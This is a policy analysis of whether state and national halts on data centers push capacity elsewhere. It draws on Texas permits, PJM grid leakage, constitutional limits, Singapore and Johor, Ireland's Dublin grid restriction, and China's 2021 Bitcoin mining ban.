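Hinojosa takes office in Texas on 19 January 2027, nine weeks after TCEQ resumed issuing permits. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that developers are hurrying to get approvals before then. Nancy Sims, a political scientist at the University of Houston, told a local television station that a moratorium could cover only new projects, because a governor can't freeze one halfway through construction. If she is right, each permit issued before January reduces what the halt can cover. Arizona developers similarly rushed to apply before the state closed its tax exemption.

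Hinojosa has said she would keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new protections. Its regular session ends on 31 May. If the legislature acted by then and approvals resumed at once, a freeze that began on her first day would last a little over four months. If approvals resumed only when new laws took effect in late summer, it would last seven months or more. A project due in late 2028 might still finish on time after the shorter pause but not after the longer one.

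Abbott's decision to resume permits may also have made a compromise less likely. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen expect the decision to strengthen demands within Hinojosa's party that she take a firm stand, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*.

### Is capacity going abroad?

There is little evidence so far that companies will respond by building elsewhere, including overseas, though some executives and analysts have suggested it. Baron Fung of the research firm Dell'Oro Group said after the election that companies may shift projects, though he expected the overall buildout to continue. In September, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had developments across the United States and abroad, so it did not depend on a single location. *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem* (Herrera, 2026)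 reports both remarks. Neither man identified a project that had left the country because of a halt.

Musk wrote on election night that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now", but two weeks later SpaceX had its Texas air permit. The rush for permits suggests that other developers also prefer to stay, since they would have less reason to hurry if they were about to leave.

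The dates of corporate announcements can also mislead. A company that names a foreign site the day after an election must have chosen it before the vote, since negotiating for land and power and getting board approval take months. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities that host its data centers, and it had presumably also been preparing them before the vote. The company might still have been reacting to politics, because opposition to data centers had been growing all year and executives could see the polls, but the announcement could not have been a response to the result.

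The evidence would be stronger if a company dropped a named project in a state with a halt and then added similar capacity abroad beyond what it had already planned. Even then, the halt might not be the cause, because a shortage of power in the United States would push companies abroad even without a halt. Morgan Stanley bases its estimate that 14 GW of American demand could shift to Asia through 2030 on that shortage.

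SemiAnalysis expects the world to add a little over 50 GW in 2027, about two thirds of it in the 20 largest American state markets. That forecast doesn't show an exodus, but companies committed to most of those sites before the statewide halts began, so it is weak evidence of where they will build in 2029 or 2030.

### Leakage inside a shared grid

If a state halts data centers to protect household electricity bills, a project in a neighboring state may still raise those bills, because electricity grids often cross state lines. PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves the District of Columbia and all or part of 13 states, including Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia.

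PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers. A new data center increases the capacity PJM must buy, and if supply is tight, the auction price rises for everyone in the region.

Suppose Ohio blocks a 1 GW data center, the developer builds it in Pennsylvania, and the extra demand raises the capacity price in both states by $20 per kilowatt a year. If Ohio's customers need 10 GW, or 10 million kilowatts, they pay another $200 million a year. They would have paid much the same if the data center had been built in Ohio, but the state would also have collected taxes from it.

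Ohio would still avoid most of the cost of local lines and substations for the site. If the transmission lines between the two states were full, power prices could also rise less in Ohio than in Pennsylvania. The halt would protect Ohio's customers more from costs that arise near the data center than from the cost of a regional shortage of power plants.

New York and Texas are in a better position. New York has its own grid operator, although the state trades power with its neighbours. ERCOT operates entirely within Texas and has only small links to other grids, so a data center that moved from Dallas to Oklahoma would take almost all of its demand off the Texas system.

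For a state that wants to limit electricity bills, the useful number is therefore the share of blocked capacity that is built elsewhere on the same grid. If a halt blocks 10 GW and companies build 7 GW elsewhere, including 5 GW on the shared grid, the ordinary leakage rate is 70%, but the rate that matters for regional power prices is 50%.

### What states can do together

States on the same grid could adopt a halt jointly through an interstate compact, an agreement that legally binds its members. The Great Lakes Compact, which took effect in 2008, is a precedent. Eight states agreed to ban most diversions of water out of the lakes' basin, so the ban covers the basin's entire American side. A data center compact among the PJM states could likewise cover the whole grid, but only if all of them joined. A state that stayed out could attract the displaced projects and pass some of the resulting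 power costs on to its neighbours.

The Constitution requires Congress to consent to interstate compacts, although the Supreme Court has long applied this requirement only to compacts that could increase state power at the expense of federal authority. A joint halt on an industry of national importance might well need consent. Congress usually consents by passing a law, which the president can veto. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but President Trump has been among the industry's strongest supporters.

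States can avoid some of this difficulty by passing matching laws without a binding agreement. Northeastern states did so with the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which limits carbon dioxide from power plants through each member's own rules. But any member can leave, and plants in non-member states can still sell power into the same grids.

States may find it easier to agree on common rules for connecting to the grid than on a halt. If every large customer had to pay for its own connection and supply new generation, a developer would gain less by crossing a state line. Texas is writing such a rule for the ERCOT region. Its proposed standard contract would make data centers pay the full cost of their connection facilities and disclose their water and energy use. New York plans to make data centers either pay more for energy or supply their own, according to Brown's *New York governor orders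 first statewide data center moratorium*.

SemiAnalysis worries less about conditions like these than about pauses, because a developer can usually meet the conditions by spending more. The conditions are also less likely to cause leakage, since paying for a grid upgrade may cost less than starting again elsewhere. But they would do little to help a government limit the amount of computing.

States that share a grid cannot set all of its rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates wholesale power prices and interstate transmission. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland programme that guaranteed a new power plant a different price from the one set in PJM's auction. A state can decide whether to permit a data center within its borders, but it cannot change the regional auction to protect its residents from the effect of a neighbouring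 state's data center on power prices.

### The Commerce Clause

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts also read it as a limit on state laws that discriminate against interstate trade or burden it too heavily. A halt that treats local and out-of-state developers alike should usually survive, because under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) a challenger would have to show that the burden on interstate trade was clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. A halt that exempted only companies based in the state would be much harder to defend.

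The limit becomes more serious when a state tries to stop its power from serving data centers elsewhere. New Hampshire once ordered a utility to stop exporting hydroelectric power so that local customers could benefit from it. The Supreme Court rejected the order in *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982). Ohio, for example, probably could not forbid its power plants from selling to the grid merely because a Pennsylvania data center would use the electricity.

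A state can have some influence over what happens outside its borders by regulating sales inside them. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs raised in close confinement, even when the farm is in another state. A state might try to apply the same reasoning to AI services sold to its residents. But pork is a physical product sold in California, and it is an open question whether courts would accept a similar rule for computing done in a data center outside the state.

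### Federal land

Developers could also avoid a state's halt by building on federal land inside the state. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy selected four of its sites for private AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. None is in New York, Texas or Oregon, but the federal government owns land in all three.

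A state's power over a data center on federal land depends on which approval it withholds. Local zoning generally cannot override the federal government's decision about how to use its land. State environmental rules are more likely to apply. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to rule out state environmental conditions on a private mine in a national forest, while assuming that federal law would override state land-use planning there. The Clean Air Act also requires federal facilities to follow state air-pollution rules, with some exceptions.

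A halt on air permits, like those in Texas and Oregon, might therefore delay a gas-powered data center on federal land when a zoning ban could not. The developer would probably argue that the state was using an environmental permit to make a land-use decision. Congress has exclusive authority over some older federal sites, so many newer state laws do not apply there. Congress could also exempt data centers on federal land from state halts.

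## Singapore and Dublin: halts in two regional hubs

The American statewide halts are too recent to show where most of the blocked capacity will go. Restrictions in two regional hubs are older. Singapore began restricting data centers in 2019, and Ireland began restricting new grid connections around Dublin in late 2021. Singapore's developers could relocate much more easily, because the Malaysian state of Johor, where land and power cost less, is about a kilometre away across a strait. Dublin's developers had to choose between parts of Ireland with weaker grids and other countries across the sea.

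### Singapore's pause, 2019 to 2022

In 2019 Singapore's government told data center companies that it would temporarily stop releasing state land to them and stop data center development on existing state land. The state owns most of the country's land, so this came much closer to a full halt than Oregon's first freeze on state land did.

The government wanted to slow a rapid expansion. Over five years it had approved 14 data centers with 768 MW of IT capacity (the power available to the computers alone), up from 12 with 307 MW in the five years before. Chan Chun Sing, then trade and industry minister, gave these figures to parliament in MTI's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) and noted that data centers use a lot of water and electricity. They accounted for about 7% of Singapore's electricity use in 2020, according to ITPro's *Why Singapore stopped building data centres*.

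Projects that already had approval went ahead. In 2021 Singapore had more than 70 data centers with about 1,000 MW of IT capacity, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). In the same reply the next minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the government had finished its review and would be more selective about new projects.

### Selective awards after the pause

The government reopened applications in July 2022. It would allow at most 60 MW of new capacity a year, in blocks of 10 to 30 MW, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. New sites also needed a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or less. PUE is a facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers.

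A year later the government awarded 80 MW to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *Four operators approved to expand data centres; 200MW of new capacity allocated*. DayOne, formerly the international business of GDS, did not break ground on its site until July 2025, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore's DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* (2025).

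In May 2024 the government said it aimed to provide at least 300 MW more data-center capacity. It opened a second call for applications on 1 December 2025 and received more than 20 proposals. On 21 August 2026 it provisionally awarded 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. All four will build on Jurong Island, an industrial zone, and must get at least half their power from sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels on the building, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). The second call lowered the maximum PUE to 1.25, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Second Data Centre Call For Application*. The government will consider in 18 to 24 months whether to hold another call.

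Singapore awarded 280 MW through the two calls in the seven years after the pause began, or 40 MW a year. The 768 MW approved over five years averages about 154 MW a year. The pause began during those five years, so the earlier pace may have been higher. The formal halt lasted three years, but Singapore has restricted new capacity ever since.

### What Johor and Batam have built

Published totals for Johor and for Batam, an Indonesian island just south of Singapore, often combine working data centers with construction sites and early plans. DC Byte (2024), a market research firm, states that its Johor total covers every stage from live to early planning. The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* reports estimates for both places that BMI, a research company in the Fitch group, published in June 2024, but doesn't give the stages they cover. Business Today's *Singapore's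 Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* reports figures for the first half of 2026 that the property firm Cushman & Wakefield separated by stage.

| Date | Place | Operating | Under construction | Planned | All stages, or stage unclear | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2022 | Johor | – | – | 254 MW (two announced projects) | – | iTnews Asia |
| About 2022 | Batam | – | – | 58 MW (two announced projects) | – | iTnews Asia |
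| February 2024 | Johor | – | – | – | over 1,500 MW | DC Byte |
| June 2024 | Johor | – | – | – | over 1,800 MW | The Star |
| June 2024 | Batam | – | – | – | 285 MW | The Star |
| First half of 2026 | Johor | 1,110 MW | 602 MW | 2,486 MW | 4,198 MW | Business Today |

Johor's total, including capacity not yet running, nearly tripled from 1,500 MW in 2024 to 4,198 MW in 2026, but only 1,110 MW (26%) of the 2026 total was operating. If the same share was operating in February 2024, Johor had about 400 MW running then, and it may well have had less because the market was younger. On that assumption, at least 700 MW of Johor's operating capacity opened after February 2024, well after Singapore ended its formal halt.

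Capacity estimates can also change when firms count differently, even if nothing is built. BMI raised its estimate of Singapore's live capacity from 876 MW to 1,400 MW in 2024, probably because it had started to include sites that Amazon, Google and Microsoft own and rarely disclose. Combining figures from different firms is therefore a poor way to track capacity over time, and there is too little data on Batam to estimate how much capacity is operating there.

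### How much of Johor's growth did the halt cause?

Data-center developers said at the time that Singapore's halt was sending them to its neighbours. Chris Street of the property firm JLL told iTnews Asia that local and foreign operators were showing more interest in Johor's capital, Johor Bahru, and in Batam as alternatives to investing directly in Singapore. Dave Newitt, chief executive of Yondr, which planned a 200 MW site in Johor, said that land constraints in surrounding markets were already sending investment to Malaysia. GDS announced 54 MW in Johor and 28 MW in Batam, then won capacity in Singapore's first call. GDS's successor, DayOne, treats Johor, Batam and Singapore as parts of one regional strategy.

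Building in Johor works partly because it is close to Singapore. A signal covers 30 km of optical fibre in about 0.15 milliseconds, so most customers in Singapore would not notice if their data was across the strait. Johor's growth also fits the timing of Singapore's halt. DC Byte found in early 2024 that Johor had added most of its total capacity, counting every stage of development, in the previous three years.

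Credit analysts have drawn the same conclusion. Moody's said in July 2024 that Malaysia was benefiting directly from Singapore's moratorium, according to The Star's *Moody's Ratings*. BMI described a "rapid migration" of data centers to Johor and Batam, although the investments it cited were new sites, not relocated data centers. In August 2026 Fitch Ratings said it expected much of the demand left over from Singapore's second call to go to Johor. BMI and Fitch Ratings belong to the same group, so their views are not fully independent. None of these analysts estimated how large Johor's data-center market would have become without the halt.

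Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*, a law firm's overview, lists Johor's other attractions as low power costs, tax allowances and a new special economic zone shared with Singapore. It also reports that Malaysia's largest data center market was still the Klang Valley, the region around Kuala Lumpur, some 300 km from Singapore. Moody's expected emerging markets including India, Thailand and the Philippines to grow by 29% to 48% through 2025, and a boom on that scale would have reached Johor as well. Some of the evidence in Moody's note is also about Malaysia as a whole, including commitments of $2 billion from Google and $6 billion from Amazon, to be spent by 2037.

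Investment in Johor kept growing after Singapore's halt ended in 2022. This is limited evidence against the halt as the main cause, because Singapore awarded only 80 MW between then and 2026, and a company that wanted 200 MW on one site still could not get it there in 2024. But the AI boom began in the same period and made companies want far larger sites, so the effects of Singapore's limits and of the boom are hard to separate.

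The leakage rate depends heavily on how much capacity Johor would have had without Singapore's restrictions, as a hypothetical calculation shows. If Singapore had continued to approve 154 MW a year, it would have approved about 1,080 MW in seven years, or 800 MW more than it awarded. Johor now has 1,110 MW operating. If Johor would have had 300 MW anyway, the restrictions added 810 MW there, and the leakage rate is about 100%. If cheap power and the AI boom would have brought 800 MW anyway, the restrictions added 310 MW, and the rate is 39%.

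The 800 MW figure is also uncertain. Wong Wai Meng, chairman of the industry group SGTech, estimated that Singapore had forgone 200 MW during the pause itself, whereas three years at the earlier pace would have added about 460 MW. Some of the approved capacity would also still be under construction today.

A better estimate of the halt's effect on Johor would require yearly figures for Johor's operating capacity, starting before 2019, and a comparison with places that had similar costs but no halted hub next door. Thailand is one candidate. The Klang Valley has the same Malaysian taxes and power prices as Johor, but it may also have taken some of Singapore's displaced customers, which would make the effect on Johor look too small. A researcher could use a method called synthetic control, which weights several such markets so that together they match Johor's growth before the halt, but Johor's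 market was probably so small then that there would be little to match.

Whether capacity in Johor counts as leakage from Singapore's halt also depends on who uses it. A bank that serves Singapore might have rented space there if it could, so its capacity in Johor would count. Chinese AI firms that use Malaysian data centers because they cannot freely import the best chips would have had a reason to come even without the halt.

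Singapore's prices suggest that some customers did not want to leave. Cushman & Wakefield reported in 2022 that less than 2% of the country's data center space was vacant and that prices had risen since 2020, because the moratorium had cut supply while demand stayed strong. If Johor had suited every customer equally well, operators in Singapore could not have charged much more. The property firm CBRE estimated that occupancy in Singapore was still above 95% in the first half of 2026.

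The outcome was fairly good for Singapore. It wanted to limit the use of its electricity and water, and Johor's data centers use Malaysia's instead. Singapore also cited its climate commitments, but relocation helps less with those because Malaysia still depends heavily on fossil fuels.

### Malaysia's own limits

Malaysia has since become more selective. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that about one and a half to two years earlier, the government had begun limiting approvals for data centers unrelated to AI or other high-value technology. It had also halted new applications that sought to benefit from cheap water and energy, according to Newswav's *Approvals for new non-AI data centres halted, says PM*. He cited official projections that supply would be sufficient for AI facilities for another one to two years.

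The national water regulator has proposed limits on data centers' water use, and the authorities have tightened requirements on power efficiency and renewable energy. Fitch thinks these rules may slow construction and raise its cost. Only 0.7% of Johor's colocation space, which operators rent out to other companies, was vacant in the first half of 2026, so most new customers will have to wait for new buildings.

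Malaysia's limits apply mainly to ordinary storage and cloud computing. Singapore's second call also favoured proposals that would bring advanced AI computing to the country. Both governments are saving scarce power and water for AI, so their limits would do little to slow its development.

### What Ireland restricted

On 23 November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to assess applications from data centers against four criteria. A minister's answer to the Oireachtas (2024), the Irish parliament, sets them out:

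- whether the site is in a constrained part of the grid;
- whether the applicant can bring generators or storage on site that at least match its demand;
- whether it can use that equipment to take less from the grid on request;
- whether it can reduce its consumption on request.

The minister said the direction was not a moratorium, and its text did not ban anything. But EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage grid, gave the most weight to location. Just before Christmas 2021, it began telling companies that new data centers in the Dublin area would get no connection until at least 2028, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. The law firm William Fry, in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, calls the result a de facto moratorium, which is a fair description for a company without a connection agreement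 in Dublin.

Companies with an agreement could continue. Eight data centers were under construction around Dublin in January 2022, and developers had planning permission for 30 more, though permission to build did not guarantee a connection. Data centers used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015, 22% in 2024 and, according to Data Centre Review's *Data centres could have gas supplies cut under new Irish rules*, 23% in 2025. EirGrid forecasts a share of 31% by 2034 from projects that already have contracts. Contracted capacity is 2 GW, so the restriction will limit Irish data centers long before it reduces their electricity use, if it ever does.

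### Where the Irish projects went

Few data centers could go elsewhere in Ireland. When the restriction began, 65 of the country's 70 data centers were in the Dublin area. RTÉ noted that other regions have the power, industrial land and fast fibre that a data center mainly needs, but that companies with several linked sites prefer to keep them close together. The western grid also has little spare capacity. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) estimates that the areas around Galway, Limerick and Cork could take 150 to 300 MW in total, and advises developers to assume that new connections there will have to wait until the mid-2030s.

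A data center that moved from Dublin to Belfast would still add to demand on the same grid, because Northern Ireland and the Republic share one synchronised power system.

There is little evidence that projects have moved abroad from Ireland. EirGrid warned the government of a possible mass exodus if companies could not get connections, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EirGrid warns Irish government mass exodus of data centers possible*. In January 2022, RTÉ found no sign that operators were abandoning their Irish plans. A later EirGrid survey found interest in another 6 GW of data centers in Ireland, enough to double the system's peak demand. Companies are evidently still interested, but expressing interest commits them to little, and a company could remain interested in Dublin while building the same capacity in another country. Ireland has no neighboring hub like Johor, so any projects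 that left would probably be spread across several large markets, where they would be hard to notice.

Operators' clearest response was to turn to gas. The Currency's *Gassed up* reports that the 2021 rules led several to switch to the gas network and generate power on site. According to figures given to the Oireachtas (2024), 11 data centers had contracts for gas connections by February 2024, with a combined maximum load of 2,100 MW, and five of them were connected. By June 2025 seven were connected and another 15 were waiting. The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025) reported that those 15 would have raised the total to about 7,400 MW.

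These figures greatly overstate how much computing runs on gas. Gas networks usually measure the energy in the fuel, and a generator that turned 40% of it into electricity would produce 840 MW from 2,100 MW of gas. A minister told the Oireachtas (2023) that most of the sites were also expected to have an ordinary grid connection, and that many wanted gas for backup. The Currency reports a forecast that data centers will use 2,608 gigawatt-hours from the gas network in 2032, or about 300 MW on average. If the forecast covers the same 11 contracts, those sites would use about a seventh of their maximum. The Irish government does not support "islanded" data centers, which run mainly on fossil fuel without a grid connection, but in 2023 Gas Networks Ireland could not say how many of its customers, if any, were islanded.

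Gas is becoming scarce as well. Gas Networks Ireland said in June 2025 that it was not contracting new data center connections. By August it had 17 pending applications from potential industrial customers for 5,466 MW of gas, according to Philip Lee's *CRU Proposed Direction On Interruptible Gas Connections* (2026). The regulator has since proposed interruptible connections, under which the network could cut off a data center's gas. An analysis reported by Data Centre Review found that within six or seven years Ireland could be short of 9% to 18% of the gas it needs in severe cold weather, unless more import capacity is built than is now planned.

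### The 2025 connection policy

In December 2025 the CRU replaced its 2021 direction. A data center must still provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the most power it may draw from the grid, but the output must now be sold into the wholesale electricity market. The data center must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand from new renewable projects in the Republic, and has six years to get them running. According to the CRU, the grid operators must now assess each site individually instead of treating whole regions alike, as they did before. Applications already in progress stay under the old rules.

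Data centers of 10 MVA (roughly 10 MW) or more face stricter terms. Their generation needs its own grid connection, and EirGrid decides when it runs. McCann FitzGerald's *Storm in a DCCOPP* explains that the data center cannot open until that generation is ready. A grid-connected plant protects other customers better than a private gas plant would, because it can help supply the country when power is short. The CRU has acknowledged that this arrangement may also increase demand for gas.

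In Dublin the policy has changed little so far. When a fault occurs on a power line, nearby generators feed a surge of current into it, and circuit breakers have to be strong enough to interrupt the surge. Dublin's grid is already close to the limit of what its breakers can interrupt. A new data center would have to bring generators, which would make the surge larger, so EirGrid considers the greater Dublin area fully constrained. It says the solution is a much larger network of 400-kilovolt lines around the city, some of which are only now moving from planning consent to construction.

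## China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining: a national halt whose effects were measured

Researchers could follow the effects of China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining month by month, but nobody has measured how much of Johor's growth came from Singapore's halt.

Computers that mine Bitcoin make vast numbers of guesses, and the first to find a valid answer adds a block of transactions to the currency's shared ledger and earns new bitcoin. The network adjusts the difficulty of finding an answer to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. Anyone can estimate the total rate of guessing, called the hashrate, from the difficulty and the time between blocks.

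Analysts measure the hashrate in exahashes per second (EH/s), or quintillions of guesses per second. They can estimate the world total without knowing where the machines are. If a country orders its miners to stop and they do, the total falls.

### The fall and the recovery

China's share of the world's hashrate was already falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). Michel Rauchs worked at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the university research centre that compiles the main country-by-country hashrate series.

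The Chinese government announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, and by late June most miners had switched off their machines. The government cited financial stability and energy conservation as reasons, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). Estecahandy (2023), in *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, adds that coal prices were rising sharply and that the government was tightening its control over electronic payments.

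*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the world's total hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021. It reached its lowest point, 57.47 EH/s, on 27 June, though a figure for one day is noisy because finding a block is partly luck. By 21 December, about six months later, it was back up to 193.64 EH/s, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes as an almost full recovery. The total set a new record of 248 EH/s in February 2022.

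The table combines the Centre's figures with those in DSHR's Blog's *The Great Mining Migration* (2021) and TRT World's *China remerges as major bitcoin mining hub despite ban* (2022). The approximate world totals are one country's hashrate divided by its share.

| Month | World (EH/s) | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 161 | 70.9 (44%) | – | 12 (7.3%) |
| August 2021 | 121 | 0 | 42.7 (35.4%) | 21.9 (18.1%) |
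| September 2021 | 137 | 30.5 (22.3%) | 38 (27.7%) | – |
| January 2022 | 188 | 39.6 (21.1%) | 71.0 (37.8%) | 24.8 (13.2%) |

The United States gained the most hashrate. Its total had already risen from 15.7 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.2 EH/s in June, and it nearly tripled by January 2022. Georgia, Texas and Kentucky had more than half of the US hashrate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that miners went there for cheap electricity, available space to host their machines and favourable state laws.

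### Why mining recovers after a ban

Bitcoin's rules fix the number of new coins miners can earn, however many machines take part. If machines with 44% of the hashrate stop, the rest can each expect to earn about 79% more bitcoin once the difficulty has adjusted. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) argues that these higher earnings attract machines to other countries until the hashrate returns to its old level, provided the ban does not permanently change Bitcoin's price.

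Chinese miners also had practice in moving. Each year, many moved their machines from Xinjiang, where they used mainly coal power, to Sichuan for cheap hydropower during the rainy season. Rauchs found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 rainy season.

After the ban, trucks carried mining machines across the border into Kazakhstan. The sales manager of a large Kazakh mining company, which had just built a 180 MW site, told Estecahandy that dozens of people a day were calling from China to ask for space. Some Chinese owners sold their machines instead, and a dealer in Astana said he had obtained "a huge amount" of them and quickly found buyers.

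Mining machines last only two to five years, so an owner who does not move the old ones may put the replacements in another country. Within a few years, the location of mining depends more on where companies install new machines than on where the old ones went.

### How the Centre locates miners

Most miners join a pool, which combines the work of many machines and divides the rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that three or four pools use internet addresses to report which countries their members connect from. These pools account for 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate, and the Centre applies their country shares to the global total.

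The pools in the Centre's sample may not be typical, since those once headquartered in China dominate it. The Centre acknowledges that early versions of its map appeared to give China too much weight. The sample also changed in February 2021, when Foundry, an American pool, joined. That alone could have raised the American share, so part of the shift from China to the United States before the ban may reflect the change in sample.

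The addresses may also give the wrong country. In August 2021 the series put 4.7% of world mining in Ireland and 4.5% in Germany, although the Centre knew of no meaningful mining in either. The Centre considers the series least reliable after a sudden shock such as a ban.

The world total provides an independent check on the initial shutdown. It fell by 38%, close to China's share before the ban, so most Chinese machines must really have stopped. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) draws the same conclusion from this comparison.

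The zero for August is much less believable. A month later the series recorded 30.5 EH/s in China, and the Centre thinks it unlikely that miners could have found or built that much space so quickly. Recorded capacity outside China also fell between August and September, from about 121 to 106 EH/s, and the American figure dropped by nearly 5 EH/s, even though machines were still arriving from China. Probably 14 EH/s or more of the capacity recorded abroad in August was actually in China, although changes within the sample could explain some of the drop.

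A more recent University of Cambridge figure, which gives the United States 75.4% of mining activity, needs even more caution because it covers only the 49 companies in a 2025 survey, not the whole world. CoinGeek noted that American companies were much more likely to take part and that the survey had no data on China.

### How much capacity moved

The table gives a rough leakage rate for the first three months. From May to August, China's recorded hashrate fell by 70.9 EH/s and all other countries' rose by about 30, a rate of 43%. If 14 EH/s of the August capacity recorded in other countries was still in China, those countries gained about 16 EH/s and China lost about 57, so the rate was a little under 30%. Some of the foreign growth would have happened without the ban, which would make the true rate lower still.

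Between May 2021 and January 2022, other countries added 58 EH/s and China lost 31, so the same calculation gives a leakage rate of about 185%. The ban cannot have caused all of that growth. Bitcoin's price roughly doubled between late June and early November 2021, and a higher price makes more machines worth installing everywhere.

So even with monthly data, it is hard to calculate how much capacity the ban moved. The data do show that the fall in world capacity was large but brief. The later total might still have been higher without the ban.

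The ban achieved more for China's domestic aims than for the climate. Before it took effect, Sang and colleagues predicted that a Chinese ban would cut emissions by 0.2% if miners spread among other leading countries in proportion to the mining already there, or raise them by 4.4% if miners moved to where profits were highest. Ibañez and colleagues prefer the first assumption, because miners' existing locations reflect political and practical factors that a simple cost model leaves out. Later research cited by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggested that the ban had worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint.

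### Mining in China after the ban

By January 2022, China's hashrate had recovered to 39.6 EH/s, more than half its level the previous May. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance concluded that substantial underground mining had developed there.

The Centre has not updated its map since that month, so later estimates come from companies that serve the industry. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share at 14.1% in late 2025, third behind the United States and Russia. CryptoQuant, a data company, estimated 15% to 20%, according to a report reposted by LexisNexis (2025). The South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) attributes the revival to cheap electricity and a data-center boom in some energy-rich provinces.

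The authorities still enforce the ban at times. After they shut down miners in Xinjiang in December 2025, China's share of global hashrate fell to 12.0% by the second quarter of 2026, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). That was about 120 EH/s, more than before the ban, although newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity.

China's experience suggests that a government can shut down most of an industry quickly but must continue inspections to keep it shut. Liu Honglin, a Chinese lawyer quoted in the report that LexisNexis reposted, doubted that any government could completely stop such a profitable business.

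A ban on large AI data centers should be easier to enforce than a ban on Bitcoin mining. A mining business can consist of a few machines, while a 300 MW data center needs a substation and appears in satellite images. But someone still has to check for violations, as the Texas permit freeze showed.

### Kazakhstan's power shortage

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and was close to China, but its grid could not absorb the new demand. Electricity use rose by 8% in 2021, compared with 1% to 2% in earlier years. On 25 January 2022 a blackout cut power to southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan for around twelve hours.

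Estecahandy concludes that mining accelerated the breakdown of an electricity network in Kazakhstan that was already failing. Many of the country's power stations and lines date from the Soviet period, and the lines from the north, where most of the stations are, cannot carry enough electricity to the south.

The government had begun to restrict miners before the blackout, and afterward it went much further, raising taxes and asking most miners to stop. In March 2022 it announced the closure of 106 sites, 51 of them by force. The closures also served a political purpose, because some of the sites belonged to associates of the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, whose influence his successor was trying to reduce.

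A law that took effect in April 2023 requires licences for both the site and the machines. Sites in dedicated buildings must be in industrial zones or at least away from homes. The law also requires miners to buy electricity from abroad, which in practice means Russia.

Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October 2021. Philpot estimates it at about 18 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026, or 1.8% of a world total that had grown much larger. Kazakhstan became less welcoming once the displaced capacity strained its resources, as did Malaysia, which later limited some data centers. The machines could be moved again, and an employee of one Western mining company told Estecahandy that the company would not return.

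### How AI hardware differs

Mining machines are much easier to relocate than AI hardware. Each machine computes its guesses independently, so it needs only enough bandwidth to receive small tasks from its pool and send back occasional results. AI training chips need very fast links to one another. Inference is more like mining, but a large model still needs several closely linked chips.

Mining machines can also run in simple buildings. In southern Kazakhstan many owners put them in shipping containers. In the north, where snow could get into containers and destroy the machines, companies adapted old industrial buildings or built new ones. A recent mining machine draws about 3.5 kilowatts, according to figures in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). One rack of Nvidia's AI chips draws about as much power as 30 of these machines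 and needs liquid cooling. A container site or an old factory would need extensive rebuilding to hold thousands of such racks.

AI hardware also costs far more per gigawatt. At the prices in the Cambridge report, mining machines that draw a gigawatt cost about $1.8 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $30 billion for AI hardware. The owner of idle AI chips therefore loses more each day and would pay more to get them running again. But even an owner willing to pay more cannot immediately get a suitable building with power, and the best AI chips need an American licence to enter some countries.

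The capacity that left China was modest by the standards of AI in 2026. If the machines of 2021 used 50 to 90 joules per trillion guesses, all of China's miners drew roughly 3.5 to 6.4 GW. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW to open in the United States in 2027.

Mining therefore suggests a rough upper bound on how quickly AI hardware already in operation could move after a national ban. Even for these portable machines, the leakage rate was at most about 43% in the first three months. The world total recovered in six months partly because of new machines and miners who restarted in China, so relocation alone would have taken longer.

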